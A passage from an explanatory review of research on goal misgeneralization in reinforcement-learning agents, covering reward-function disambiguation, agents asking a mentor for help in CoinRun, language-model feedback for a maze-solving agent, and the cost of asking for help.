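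The researchers tried two ways of using the two functions. A "prudent" agent maximised their average and collected the coin in 65.42% of new levels. In the other version, a person could look at one typical high-scoring image for each function and choose one of the functions. The agent then trained on the chosen function for 100,000 steps and collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. The standard agent collected it in 59.13%.

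A single answer from a person was very useful because the algorithm had already reduced the ambiguity to a clear choice. Finding two reward functions that correspond to meaningful goals is likely to be much harder outside a simple game. The method also needs images from the new environment before it can learn what to ask. The experiment covers only one game, and the company has kept the details of the algorithm private.

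### Asking a mentor

An agent can also ask for help when it meets something unfamiliar. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained one CoinRun agent with the coin at the right-hand end and another with the coin in random places. The second agent acted as the mentor, choosing the first agent's next action when the first asked for help. The researchers ran each experiment on 1,000 levels.

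In the first tests, the agent asked for help when it was unsure which action to take, according to one of five measures of uncertainty. Asking improved its results with all five measures, even when it asked very rarely. But it usually asked at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin. It seldom asked when it came across a coin in the middle of a level, although it had never seen one there in training.

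The researchers then used an anomaly detector, a program that looks for inputs unlike those in training. It worked better on the agent's internal representation of the scene than on the raw image. However, an agent that asked for help at random did about as well as one using the best version of the detector, and significantly better than the agents that asked when unsure. Asking at random probably helped because some requests came early in the level, before the agent had passed the coin.

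To see how much better an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues used the test levels to train two programs to decide when to ask for help. Designers could not normally do this, since they would not have those levels in advance. Both programs did far better than every other method. The one given the raw image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The one given only the agent's internal representation asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it was not (13.4%), and tended to ask near ledges, where coins often lay.

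Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal representation did not include the coin at all. The agent had not needed to detect the coin during training. This is a serious problem for any agent that must recognise its own uncertainty, because the proxy goal that makes help necessary may also leave the agent without the information it needs to know when to ask.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), by the same four researchers, extends this work with YRC-Bench, a set of varied environments with simulated experts for comparing ways of deciding when to ask for help. The agent does not interact with the expert during training, so it must cope with an unfamiliar expert as well as a changed environment.

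### Feedback from a language model

A language model can replace some of the human feedback. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, trained a mouse in mazes where the cheese always lay in or near the top-right corner. After two-thirds of the training, they showed GPT-4 Turbo a sample of the mouse's routes and asked how its goal might fail to generalise. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 Turbo identified the cheese's consistent location as the problem.

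The researchers followed its suggestion and recorded 158 routes in mazes with the cheese elsewhere. GPT-4 compared 1,800 pairs of these routes and chose one from each pair. It tended to favour whichever route came second, so the researchers presented each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. They trained a reward model on these preferences, then used it to finish training the mouse in the original mazes.

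They measured capability by the mouse's reward in the training mazes and generalisation by its reward when the cheese could be anywhere. Capability stayed at its maximum throughout. Generalisation was better than with ordinary training for seven of the ten sizes of region in which the cheese could appear during training, and the same for the other three. It did not improve when the cheese was always in the same place. In that case, the original mazes, where the mouse finished its training, still did not reward going to the cheese over going to the corner.

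GPT-4 correctly judged whether a route reached the cheese 77% of the time, but could solve only 10% of the mazes itself. This is encouraging because it suggests that a supervisor can help with a task it cannot do. But guessing would be right half the time, so 77% is far from reliable. When the environment can be altered and a program can supply the correct reward, the later regret-based methods that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested are a more direct remedy, because they train the agent in the mazes that distinguish between the goals.

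### The cost of asking

Asking for help takes time and effort, and the amount varies so much between applications that Trinh and colleagues left it out of their agent's reward. They instead reported the agent's performance for each percentage of steps on which it asked. In CoinRun, where a level can last 1,000 steps, asking on even 5% of steps could mean 50 requests in one level. The feedback on the maze routes required about 3,600 comparisons, counting both orders, but a language model made them all.

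A simple rule is that an agent should ask for help when the probability of a serious mistake, multiplied by the harm it would cause, exceeds the burden of asking. If a mistake would be 1,000 times as bad as asking, the agent should ask whenever the probability is above 0.1%. The agent must therefore estimate that probability well in unfamiliar situations, which the CoinRun agents could not do.

Help is useful only if the person who answers knows what to do. An engineer who overlooks certain faults in code would give the agent wrong answers about those faults. The agent may also have no time to wait for an answer, for instance when a vehicle is about to crash. A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* worried that in a world with many such systems, something unfamiliar to one may be unfamiliar to all, so they could all stop and ask for help at once.
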